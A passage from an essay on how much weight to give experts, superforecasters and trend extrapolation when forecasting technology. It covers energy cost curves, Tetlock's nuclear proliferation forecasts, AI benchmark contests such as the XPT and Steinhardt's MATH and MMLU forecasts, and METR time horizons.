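Nearly all of the forecasts behind the experts' poor figure came from one document, a 1964 study by the RAND Corporation, so the figure reflects that study more than experts in general. Results for the quantitative forecasts also varied widely, from 68% in a NASA report on space to 20% in a United Nations report on agriculture. Much of the quantitative category consisted of UN projections of urban and rural population, and projecting population is a different task from predicting inventions.

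The scoring rule may also hide a real decline in accuracy over longer periods. Mullins found that forecasts more than 20 years ahead succeeded about as often as ten-year forecasts (36% and 34%). But a 30-year forecast could miss by nine years and still count as a success, while a ten-year forecast could miss by only three.

Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), the grantmaker that commissioned the study, concluded that it was difficult to learn much from this or similar reviews. One reason is vague wording. The 1964 study included a forecast that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it's unclear whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count. Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. Mullins's team found that two sources gave substantially different figures for the number of older teenagers and adults in the US in 2000.

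Most old forecasts also lack probabilities, so we can't check their calibration. There is usually no baseline either. For example, nobody polled other informed people in 1967 about Kahn and Wiener's list, so we can't tell whether its 45% success rate was good. Forecasters often had little incentive to be accurate, because nobody had a concrete plan to check their forecasts. Forecasting methods also weren't assigned at random, so a method's success rate partly reflects which questions its users chose.

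### Old predictions of human-level AI

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found a similar lack of specialist advantage in the past AI predictions they collected for *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Of the 257 predictions in their database, 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI. More than a third of those put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Experts' timelines looked much like those of non-experts, and both looked like old predictions that had already failed.

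Many of the predicted dates had not yet passed, so Armstrong and Sotala could mostly compare the predictions with each other rather than check their accuracy. Even so, the result is a reason to give less weight to an expert's date for human-level AI. If people tend to predict it in about twenty years regardless of who they are or when they are asked, they probably aren't drawing much on specialist knowledge. The result is less relevant to narrower questions, such as next year's score on a particular test, where researchers have far more evidence to use.

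### Energy experts and cost curves

Energy technologies allow a fairer test, because they have good records of past costs and researchers have often asked experts to forecast future ones. Cost curves are the main alternative to asking experts. They assume that cost falls by a fixed percentage, either each year, in the version named after Moore's law in computing, or each time total production doubles, in the version called Wright's law.

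J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond tested the yearly version on 53 technologies in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016). They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that it falls by an average amount each year plus some random noise. This makes it possible to calculate how wrong the forecast is likely to be. If the noise has a standard deviation of *K* per year and the forecaster estimates the drift from *m* past yearly changes, then in the simplest case the standard error after *h* years is:

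Standard error = *K* × √(*h* + *h*²/*m*)

The first term comes from future noise and the second from error in estimating the trend. If *K* is 0.10, or roughly 10% a year, and there are ten past changes, the standard error is about 0.10 after one year and 0.45 after ten. An error of 0.45 on the logarithmic scale means the forecast is off by a factor of about 1.6. When Farmer and Lafond forecast from earlier points in the historical data, the errors were about as large as their full model predicted.

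In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (2021), Jing Meng and colleagues compared expert and model forecasts with the actual 2019 costs of six technologies. The expert forecasts were cost ranges from earlier surveys, and the model forecasts used only data from before various past dates. The models' ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' middle estimates were closer. Both approaches underestimated progress for almost all of the technologies.

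More recent forecasts erred in the opposite direction. The XPT, the 2022 tournament with superforecasters and domain experts, asked about the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity and about the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture directly from the air. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the results for 2024:

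| Question | Expert median | Superforecaster median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen, $ per kg | 3.50 | 4.50 | 7.50 |
| Direct air capture, million tonnes of CO₂ a year | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

Both groups were too optimistic, the experts more so. The experts' hydrogen forecast was $4 too low and the superforecasters' was $3 too low. The experts expected 60 times the actual amount of carbon capture and the superforecasters expected 32 times, so neither forecast would have been much use to a planner. Two questions on closely related technologies aren't enough to establish a general rule, and the superforecasters were further off on questions about AI tests in the same tournament.

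Always adjusting technology forecasts in one direction to correct for expert bias would therefore be a mistake. The experts in the surveys that Meng and colleagues used were too cautious about technologies whose costs were mostly falling quickly, while the XPT experts were too optimistic about technologies at a very early stage. Those early-stage technologies may not have had enough history for a reliable cost curve, but their small current values were at least a warning that much growth was still needed.

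### Forecasts of nuclear weapons and borders

The best evidence of a specialist advantage comes from politics. Philip Tetlock's earlier work found that experts struggled to forecast better in their own field than people from other fields, and had trouble beating simple extrapolation from base rates on questions such as changes of leader. As a side project, Tetlock had asked some participants for forecasts as far as 25 years ahead, the last of which could be scored in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues report the results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023).

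Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups gave the probability that each of 21 countries or other actors would openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. "Openly" meant an official declaration backed by a test explosion. The 1997 group also forecast 40 possible border changes and secessions. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give long-range forecasting a decent chance, and left out cases such as Iceland getting the bomb because anybody would get them right.

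Four people counted as proliferation specialists in 1988. In 1997, 11 counted as proliferation specialists and 9 as border specialists, because they said they had written articles or other analysis on the subject. The rest were highly educated generalists, but they weren't superforecasters, since nobody had selected them for accuracy.

Three countries on the list went nuclear, India and Pakistan with tests in 1998 and North Korea with a test in 2006. Borders changed in 9 of the 40 cases, including Sudan and Ukraine. The table shows average Brier scores, where lower is better. The base-rate forecast gives every case a probability equal to the outcome's actual frequency, which nobody could have known in advance.

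| Question | No change | Base rate | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The specialists beat both the generalists and the base rate on nuclear weapons at 10 and 25 years. They were no better than the generalists on borders, but both groups beat the base rate. So a forecaster who rejects the specialists' answer on a subject like borders shouldn't necessarily fall back on a single base rate, because well-informed non-specialists who know the individual cases can do better.

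The proliferation specialists did better than the generalists without predicting proliferation everywhere. When they gave a probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists. This is mildly surprising, because people who study a danger have professional reasons to exaggerate it.

#### The AUC measure

A follow-up paper by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), uses a measure called the *area under the curve* (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen forecast for a country that went nuclear is higher than one for a country that didn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

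The curve in the name shows the results of acting on the forecasts at different probability thresholds. A government that acted whenever a specialist's five-year probability reached 30% would have acted on 82% of the cases that happened and 4% of those that didn't. Lowering the threshold raises both percentages. The curve plots the first percentage against the second for every threshold, and the AUC is the area under the curve.

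| Question | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 0.89 | 0.97 |

At 25 years, the generalists put about 11% of pairs in the wrong order and the specialists about 3%. On borders, accuracy fell from 0.86 at five years to 0.75 at 25 for both groups. The AUC measures only how well forecasters tell likely events from unlikely ones. It would stay the same if a forecaster halved every probability, so it should be reported alongside a measure such as the Brier score.

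The forecasts for individual countries show where the specialists' edge came from. On average, the specialists gave India, Pakistan and North Korea a 71% to 75% chance of becoming nuclear states within 25 years, while the generalists gave all three just over 50%. The specialists also gave lower probabilities for Saudi Arabia (6% against 14%) and Iraq (37% against 49%), but they did worse on Iran (52% against 46%). The generalists' averages still put the three new nuclear states above Iraq and Iran, but Pakistan was only two points above Iraq. The smallest such gap in the specialists' averages was 19 points, between Pakistan and Iran.

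#### Why specialists won on one subject only

In a commentary on the study, the political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested that expertise helps when causes are moderately regular, because everyone can see a very regular pattern and nobody can find one when causes are too irregular. Building a nuclear bomb requires certain materials, skills and political decisions, which can be obtained in only a few ways, whereas borders change for many different local reasons. Tetlock and colleagues add that hardly anyone is a specialist on secession in both Canada and Sri Lanka, so an expert on one may be a generalist about the other cases.

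Another commentator, Etel Solingen, thought that generalists had relied too much on a standard theory of world politics, in which countries with hostile neighbours want nuclear weapons. In her view, specialists also knew what holds countries back, including sanctions and domestic politics. The average forecasts mostly fit this explanation. Generalists gave higher probabilities than specialists did for Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Egypt, though not for Germany, and none of those four countries went nuclear.

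Tetlock and colleagues suggest that a few questions could reproduce the specialists' reasoning: whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it sees a threat to its existence, whether allies can reassure it, and whether outside pressure can stop it. If so, much of the specialists' skill lay in choosing a good reference class, such as "countries with a weapons programme and a serious enemy" rather than "countries that might conceivably want a bomb". Nobody has yet shown that a generalist with these questions would forecast as well as the specialists.

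The specialists' advantage survived several checks, including one that dropped the easy countries and another that treated Iran as having gone nuclear, but they could still have been lucky. The result depends on three countries, and Pakistan's tests followed India's within the same year, so there were only about two separate surprises. The participants also spent only about a minute on each country and answered on a scale with steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of all answers were zero.

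Such a lead can depend on a single outcome, as it did on the nuclear-war question. The proliferation specialists put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years at 5%, and the generalists put it at 13%. None were used, so the specialists scored better. If one had been used in those ten years, the generalists would have scored better, with an average Brier score of 0.73 over the 10- and 25-year questions against the specialists' 0.85. We can't tell from one outcome on a rare event which group had the better estimate.

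### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%?

People often cite the Good Judgment Project as evidence against experts, usually with the claim that its superforecasters were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts. The number became known through a November 2013 *Washington Post* column by David Ignatius, which attributed it to a participant in the project.

The published comparison people usually have in mind is a later study by Seth Goldstein, who ran the IARPA tournament, and colleagues. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the winning team, report that the study covered 139 questions in 2013 and 2014. The Good Judgment Project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than a prediction market in which analysts traded on the outcomes. However, that method pooled answers from ordinary volunteers as well as superforecasters,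 and the study had no separate result for superforecasters.

The two sides also combined their forecasts differently, which may explain much of the gap. The Good Judgment Project gave more weight to people with good records and then pushed the combined probability closer to 0 or 100%. The analysts had only a small prediction market, and prediction markets often work badly when few people trade. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) reports that when the volunteers used a prediction market too, they did about as well as the analysts. The plain average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market.

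Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler offer some indirect evidence for superforecasters. The following year, a market of only superforecasters did about as well as the weighted method. Superforecasters would therefore plausibly have beaten the analysts, but the two markets never ran on the same questions.

Even a clear win over the intelligence analysts would be weak evidence about domain experts, because analysts specialise and the questions ranged across the world. A commenter on the review gave the example of an expert on the Horn of Africa forecasting the price of the rouble. Poor forecasts outside an expert's field don't show a lack of expertise within it. Participants chose their own questions, so some may have kept to their subject, while others may have treated the market as a break from it.

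Few studies directly compare forecasters with experts. In the best one that technicalities and colleagues found, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally. In an unpublished extension of another study, a crowd of forecasters beat a crowd of experts by about 3%. The reviewers thought expertise might matter more in machine learning, but gave this only a 40% probability. This evidence doesn't support ignoring experts, or assuming that a good generalist will be 30% better than they are.

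### A checklist for specialist advantage

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and the psychologist Gary Klein agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to learn, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Klein was known for studying people such as firefighters, who often make good decisions quickly. A firefighter soon sees whether a building behaves as expected, but someone who makes 25-year political forecasts may retire before the first one can be checked.

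The conditions fit some of the cases here better than others:

| Subject | Regular causes? | Prompt feedback? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | Fairly | No | Specialists beat generalists and the base rate |
| Border changes | No | No | Specialists and generalists tied |
| Costs of established energy technologies | Often | Partly, through yearly data | Cost curves beat experts |
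| Green hydrogen and carbon capture | Unclear, with a short record | Little | Superforecasters were closer, but both groups were far off |
| Date of human-level AI | No past cases | No | Experts sounded like non-experts |

Nuclear proliferation is an exception, because specialists forecast it well with almost no feedback on earlier forecasts. Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, and these specialists could also reason from facts about reactors, weapons programmes and alliances. Energy costs are also a difficult case, because the pattern was regular enough for experts to learn, but it was also visible in the price data, so a simple formula could use it at least as well.

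For forecasting, then, the two conditions need some additions. These questions are a reasonable way to decide whether a specialist deserves extra weight:

1. Do similar causes keep producing this kind of outcome? If not, specialist knowledge of past cases may not carry over to the next one.
2. Has the specialist made forecasts like this before and soon found out whether they were right? Years spent in the field are not a substitute.
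3. Is the pattern already visible in public data? If it is, a trend extrapolation may capture most of what the specialist knows.
4. Does the specialist know something about this case that the base rate leaves out, such as whether a country has a weapons programme?
5. Is the question really within the specialist's field? Someone who builds AI systems isn't automatically an expert on how quickly hospitals will buy them.

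A "no" to the second question matters less if the answer to the fourth is clearly "yes", as it was for nuclear proliferation. People who train models get frequent feedback on AI benchmarks, but many past scores are public. Their advantage therefore probably depends on what they know about unreleased models or the test itself, and a forecaster can ask them about that directly.

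## Weighing experts against superforecasters on AI test scores

AI experts have so far forecast scores on AI tests more accurately than superforecasters have, but both groups have usually expected too little progress. Most of the evidence comes from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt's research group began in 2021 and from the XPT in 2022. This evidence is weaker than the number of questions suggests, because most of the results share a cause.

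### The 2021 forecasts

In August 2021 Steinhardt's group commissioned forecasts of the record scores on four AI benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. It recruited forecasters through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accuracy. MATH consists of problems from school mathematics contests, and MMLU has multiple-choice questions from exams in 57 subjects, up to professional level. The third benchmark tests video recognition, and the fourth tests whether a model can still classify images altered to mislead it.

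| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. Progress was slower than forecast only on robustness to altered images. The MATH result was surprising enough that Steinhardt (2022) gave a talk, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising*, about what people should and shouldn't conclude from it.

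The forecasts for MATH missed by so much because Google happened to release its Minerva model on the day they resolved, raising the record from about 7% to 50.3%. If Google had released it a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. But the delay would only have postponed the miss, because the same forecasters expected just 21% for June 2023.

Steinhardt had thought the forecasts for MATH were too high, and was especially surprised that the forecasters expected 52% by 2025. He thought most machine-learning researchers would have done worse than the Hypermind forecasters, because he seemed to expect faster progress than most of his colleagues did. When his group first released MATH, at least one person called it pointless because the problems were so far beyond what models could do. No researchers had registered forecasts in advance, so his view of how they would have done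 was only an impression, but it suggests that generalists may have been more accurate than the experts in 2021.

Hypermind's interface may have made the forecasts look worse than they were. It limited how wide a range people could enter, at least on some questions. Eli Lifland, a participant, thought there was a 40% chance that a wider range would have covered the MMLU result, but he was 90% sure that his range for MATH would still have been too low. Another participant recalled, in a comment on Steinhardt's later review, that the site plotted the current scores. Showing current scores is usually helpful, but it may have led poorly informed forecasters to stay too close to them.

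The pay was low as well. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool for 60 to 70 people and four years of questions, or about $20 per person per question. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a separate MATH forecast by Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good track record, who used a different tool without these limits. They put roughly a 25% chance on a score above 50.3% in 2026, but models reached that score four years early. So low pay and a clumsy interface don't fully explain the miss.

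### Steinhardt's own forecasts for 2023

Steinhardt then decided to compete himself. In July 2022 he and his research group spent an hour forecasting the records for June 2023, and he published the numbers and his reasoning in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022). His post also contains two trend extrapolations, which allow a comparison between his forecast and simpler methods:

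| Forecast for June 2023 | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 50.3% | 67.5% |
| Past trend at full speed | 85.1% | 89% |
| Past trend, slowed down | 71% | 85% |
| Hypermind median | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt's median | 73% | 82% |
| Actual | 69.6% | 86.4% |

MATH scores rose by an average of 2.9 percentage points a month from March 2021 to June 2022. Steinhardt saw that fast early gains on other benchmarks had usually given way to slower ones, so he guessed that MATH scores would rise at 60% of their earlier rate. MMLU was already past its early jump, so he guessed that its scores would rise at 75% of their own earlier rate.

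He also listed ways to improve on Minerva. The model wrote many solutions to each problem and gave the most common answer. Steinhardt thought a better way of choosing among the solutions could easily add 8 points, and possibly as many as 25. More training on mathematics might add about 5 points, a better-trained underlying model 4, and better prompting 3 to 5. But he also saw a 12% chance that nobody would make significant progress. He arrived at a median of 71%, then raised it to 73% because the median on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was 74%.

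Steinhardt reported a year later in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. He had slightly overestimated progress on MATH and underestimated it on MMLU. Two results are too few to establish that he is well calibrated, but both were comfortably inside his range.

Steinhardt had written down the reasons for his forecast, so he could also check whether they explained the result. The new MATH record came from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4. He attributed roughly 9 points of the gain to a larger model with a better balance between size and training data, and 2 more to more data overall. He attributed another 8 to training the model on its own step-by-step solutions that had reached the correct answer. He subtracted a point because the model had less specialised mathematical training than Minerva. His list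 had included most of these factors in some form, but he had forgotten that larger models usually get more data too, and that a new model can be worse than the old one in some respects.

On MMLU, he had correctly expected most of the gain to come from general improvements in language models. He rated his reasoning "good but not great" on MATH and "fairly good" on MMLU.

The slowed-down trend was closer than Steinhardt's final forecast on both benchmarks, by 2 points on MATH and 3 on MMLU. His detailed list of improvements therefore didn't make his median more accurate, although it may have helped him set a sensible range. Specialist knowledge of the starting point did help on MMLU. DeepMind's Chinchilla held the record of 67.5%, but Minerva was much better at the science and mathematics questions. Steinhardt calculated that a model with the strengths of both would score 74.2%, which was higher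 than the Hypermind median, and he started his trend forecasts from there. Starting the slowed-down trend from the official record would have given 78.3%, about 8 points too low.

The trend's success on MATH also depended on the resolution rule. The team that set the new record had found a better way of choosing among solutions, which gained about 10 more points, but they had trained it on data that the rule excluded. If that method had counted, the record would have been close to 80%, and the full-speed trend would have beaten the slowed-down one. Weeks later, a version of GPT-4 that could run code reached 84.3%. Readers of Steinhardt's review disagreed about whether such a result should count, since many school mathematics contests ban calculators.

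### Steinhardt's ranking

Steinhardt ranked the Metaculus crowd slightly ahead of himself, followed by the XPT's AI experts, the XPT's superforecasters and finally the Hypermind forecasters. This ranking should be treated with some care because he was grading his own forecasts and was also responsible for settling any ambiguity about the MATH result. The Hypermind forecasts closed a month after his, which should have helped those forecasters.

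The XPT groups were harder to place because the tournament had asked about 2024, not 2023. Steinhardt compared their forecasts with what Metaculus expected for 2024 as of August 2023, on the grounds that Metaculus had done well and had an extra year of information. A forecaster's 95th percentile is the score that should have only a 5% chance of being exceeded. Metaculus gave these chances instead:

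| Chance of exceeding the group's 95th percentile | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 25% | 50% |
| XPT AI experts | 15% | 30% |

Both groups were overconfident by this measure, and the superforecasters were more so. Steinhardt's median for MATH in 2024 was almost the same as the experts' (80.7% against 80%), but his 95th percentile was 97.5% and theirs was 95%. Metaculus gave only a 7% chance of a score above his. He attributed the difference to practice, because most people new to forecasting underestimate how wide a 95% range has to be. An expert may therefore have a good central estimate and still need help with the range.

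The ranking reversed his impression from the year before, when he had thought experts were worse than the Hypermind forecasters. He suggested two explanations. In 2022 he had been thinking of hallway remarks, whereas the XPT experts wrote down numbers and had a small financial incentive to be right. Experts who agree to register forecasts may also be better informed than other experts. Either way, a researcher's casual remark deserves less weight than a formal forecast from the same person.

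### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT ran from June to October 2022. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made forecasts alone and then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members of the merged groups debated the questions and submitted forecasts again. Participants could win prizes for accuracy on the questions about 2024 and 2030, and they also had an incentive to write explanations that would improve other people's forecasts.

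The tournament had 59 questions, many of which asked about several dates. The Forecasting Research Institute counts 172 separate forecasts, of which 38 had known outcomes by mid-2025. Four concerned prominent AI achievements. These are the probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
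| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better on all four, but they still gave each outcome less than a 50% chance. The experts' forecasts may also come from only a few people. On another AI question in the tournament, five domain experts gave forecasts, compared with about 30 superforecasters.

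The experts' lead disappears across all 38 questions, on which experts forecasting in their own fields and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to be statistically significant. Experts and superforecasters were both far more accurate than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The AI outcomes were only a small part of the total, and superforecasters were more accurate than experts on climate technology.

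Individual forecasters from both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, the no-change forecast and trend extrapolation. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the largest gap between groups. So for a typical question, getting several forecasts matters more than choosing whose forecasts to get. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change forecast, but none that they beat trend extrapolation.

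### How simple formulas do on AI questions

The overall result doesn't show that a no-change forecast works for AI, where test scores changed quickly in this period. The institute's summary pools the formulas' scores across all subjects. According to the institute, the formulas did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

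The record on MATH was 50.3% at the start of the tournament's first full month. The experts' median forecast for 2024 was 80%, and the actual result was higher, so a no-change forecast missed by at least 30 points. For the 2023 scores that Steinhardt forecast, no-change was also too low, by about 19 points on both benchmarks.

Trend extrapolation did better, but it needed some judgement. A straight line through the MATH scores of March 2021 and June 2022 passes 100% before the end of 2023, so anyone using it for the XPT would have had to slow it down or cap it. The slowed-down version worked well for one year in Steinhardt's contest, although the 60% and 75% figures were rough guesses and there were only two successes.

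ForecastBench, a newer test case, compares AI systems' forecasting accuracy with that of superforecasters in 2024. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat this baseline by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2033. Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extrapolated from past improvement instead. The best AI systems had improved by 0.015 Brier points in a year and were 0.017 behind, so they should match the superforecasters after a little more than a year. The extrapolated date was November 2026, with a 95% range from January 2026 to November 2027.

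The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that a system from the company Cassi AI became statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters in July 2026. The date projected from the trend was therefore only about four months too late. The human forecasts were for when AI would beat superforecasters, so matching them doesn't strictly resolve those forecasts, but both groups' dates look too late. The superforecasters were closer than the AI experts, perhaps because forecasting is their specialty.

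### How strong is the evidence for the experts?

The four AI outcomes in the XPT seem to favour the experts heavily. One way to measure this is the *likelihood ratio*, which compares the probabilities that two forecasters gave to what happened:

Likelihood ratio = experts' probability / superforecasters' probability

For MATH the ratio is 21.4 / 9.3, or about 2.3 to 1. It is 3.5 for MMLU, 2.2 for QuALITY and 3.7 for the Olympiad. If the four questions were independent, the ratios would multiply:

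2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

(The product uses unrounded ratios.) Someone who started with no opinion about which group understood AI progress better would then be over 98% confident that the experts did.

However, the four questions were far from independent, because they all depended on whether language models would improve faster than most people expected. In the extreme case, where one result determined all the others, the other three questions would add no evidence, and the total would be between 2 and 4 to 1, depending on which question we kept. The geometric mean of the four ratios, the fourth root of 65, is 2.8.

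For cases in between, a rough method borrows the formula for the number of independent observations that *n* correlated ones are worth:

Effective number of questions = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *r* is the correlation between the questions, and the combined ratio is 2.8 raised to the effective number.

| Correlation | Effective number of questions | Combined ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 65 to 1 |
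| 0.5 | 1.6 | 5 to 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 3.4 to 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.8 to 1 |

Nobody has measured this correlation, but it was probably high. Odds of about 3 to 1 in the experts' favor seem reasonable, so someone who started out undecided would become 75% confident in the experts. That is enough confidence to act on, but it doesn't justify ignoring superforecasters.

The experts also stood to gain more from being right than to lose from being wrong. If none of the four outcomes had happened, the same multiplication would have favoured the superforecasters by only about 2 to 1. A group that gives a surprise a moderate probability gains a lot of credit if it happens and loses little if it doesn't. This is a fair reward for a good forecast, but it means one unexpectedly good period for AI can produce a large lead.

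More recent forecasts on LEAP show the same pattern. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and joined the panel in August 2025, reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts' forecasts were closer but still too low. Todd was more optimistic than most participants, but his own forecasts were also too low. He forecast that models would score 32% on the mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but they reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, but models reached 53% by the end of 2025.

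These results add some evidence because they come from a later period and mostly different tests. But they are also further examples of language models improving faster than forecasters expected, so we can't use them to judge which group would be more accurate if progress slowed. In that case, the superforecasters' lower forecasts might be more accurate.

### What did the experts know?

The experts' advantage seems to have come largely from knowing about recent results. In the first stage of the XPT, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the MATH score in 2024 was 55%, but Minerva had reached 50.3% around the time they were forecasting. They therefore gave only a 5% chance to a gain of more than about five points in two years, which makes little sense for anyone who knew the current record. According to *AI forecasting two years in*, the superforecasters had missed Minerva, while the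 AI experts' first forecasts were much higher.

Steinhardt allows that the superforecasters may have run out of time, and that the experts may have done better simply because they heard about Minerva before the deadline. He also thinks the superforecasters' mistake shows poor intuitions about AI, since a jump to 50% had seemed so unlikely to them. But Steinhardt and the Hypermind forecasters had not expected the jump either. The experts differed from the other forecasters in the first stage because they had apparently heard about Minerva.

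The superforecasters raised their MATH forecasts considerably by the final stage. One participant cited the failed 2021 forecasts as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". By contrast, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument hardly changed anyone's mind about the risks from AI. The comparison is loose because the questions are of different kinds, but it is much easier to agree on a published test score than on a theory about where AI is going.

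Forecasts of AI's inputs show a similar pattern. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares the tournament's answers with estimates by Epoch AI, a research group. The experts matched Epoch's figure of $60 million for current spending on the largest training runs, while the superforecasters said $35 million. But both groups were far below Epoch's estimate of 34% to 91% for yearly growth in that spending, with the experts at about 6% to 20% and the superforecasters at 6% to 11%. Epoch's numbers are estimates too, and "experts" here includes people from outside AI.

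Recent news can't be the whole explanation, though, because the superforecasters' final forecasts were still lower than the experts' after everyone had had months to learn about Minerva. The experts may have had a better sense of how many easy improvements remained, as Steinhardt did when he listed them. Some may also have had private information. One participant in both the XPT and the Hypermind contest said he had stayed out of the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Others with inside knowledge may have been less scrupulous, or may have let it influence their general expectations without revealing anything.

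If the experts' advantage is mostly knowledge of recent results, anyone can gain much of it by looking up the current record and considering what existing models could achieve together. Someone who does this on the day of the forecast may be better placed than an expert who answered a survey six months earlier.

### When the two groups disagree about a score

Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether the best score on some test will pass 80% within a year. A panel's experts put the probability at 60%, and its superforecasters put it at 30%. Before choosing between them, the forecaster should check when each group answered and whether a new record has been set since. If the superforecasters' median predates a jump like Minerva's, it isn't evidence of a real disagreement, and it is best to discard it or look for a newer one.

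If both groups had the same information, odds of 3 to 1 for the experts translate into weights of 75% and 25%:

0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 30% = 52.5%

The exact odds hardly matter here, since odds of 2 to 1 would give 50% and odds of 4 to 1 would give 54%.

The choice of weights matters even less when both groups are wrong in the same direction. On MATH in the XPT, the same weights would have given the actual outcome a probability of 18%, more than the superforecasters' 9% but less than the experts gave it. A forecaster would have gained more by comparing both groups with a trend. If extending the trend, with some allowance for slowing down, gives a score well above both medians, the forecaster has good reason to raise the forecast or at least widen the range upward. If both groups are already above the trend, their record of underestimating AI is not a reason to go higher.

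The 75% weight on experts applies to scores on language-model tests. Superforecasters deserve more weight when the answer depends on the wording of the resolution rule, which they tend to read carefully, or when the test measures forecasting itself, as ForecastBench does. For a test of robustness to altered images, neither the 3 to 1 odds nor the upward adjustment has much support, because the one result of that kind in Steinhardt's contest was below the forecast.

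## Deciding whether to extend a capability trend

A past trend is a useful check on forecasts by experts and superforecasters, but only if it is likely to continue. For a trend in AI capabilities to continue, companies must keep adding computing power, researchers must keep finding better algorithms, and the measure must still have room for higher results.

The best-known example is the trend in *time horizons* published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR pays professionals to do software tasks, gives models the same tasks, and fits a curve to each model's success rate as the tasks get longer, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and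 the 80% horizon is much shorter. For OpenAI's GPT-5, METR originally reported 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*.

### How a trend can slow down or speed up

Compute can't grow faster than budgets forever. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, applies this to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for good results. If a company uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning, it can increase that amount tenfold while raising the total by only 9%. If reinforcement learning already uses half of the compute, a tenfold increase would raise the total by 450%.

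The essay predicted that growth in time horizons, then about tenfold a year (a doubling every 3.6 months), would slow in 2026 or 2027 for this reason. METR was still reporting that rate in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), so there was no clear sign of the slowdown yet.

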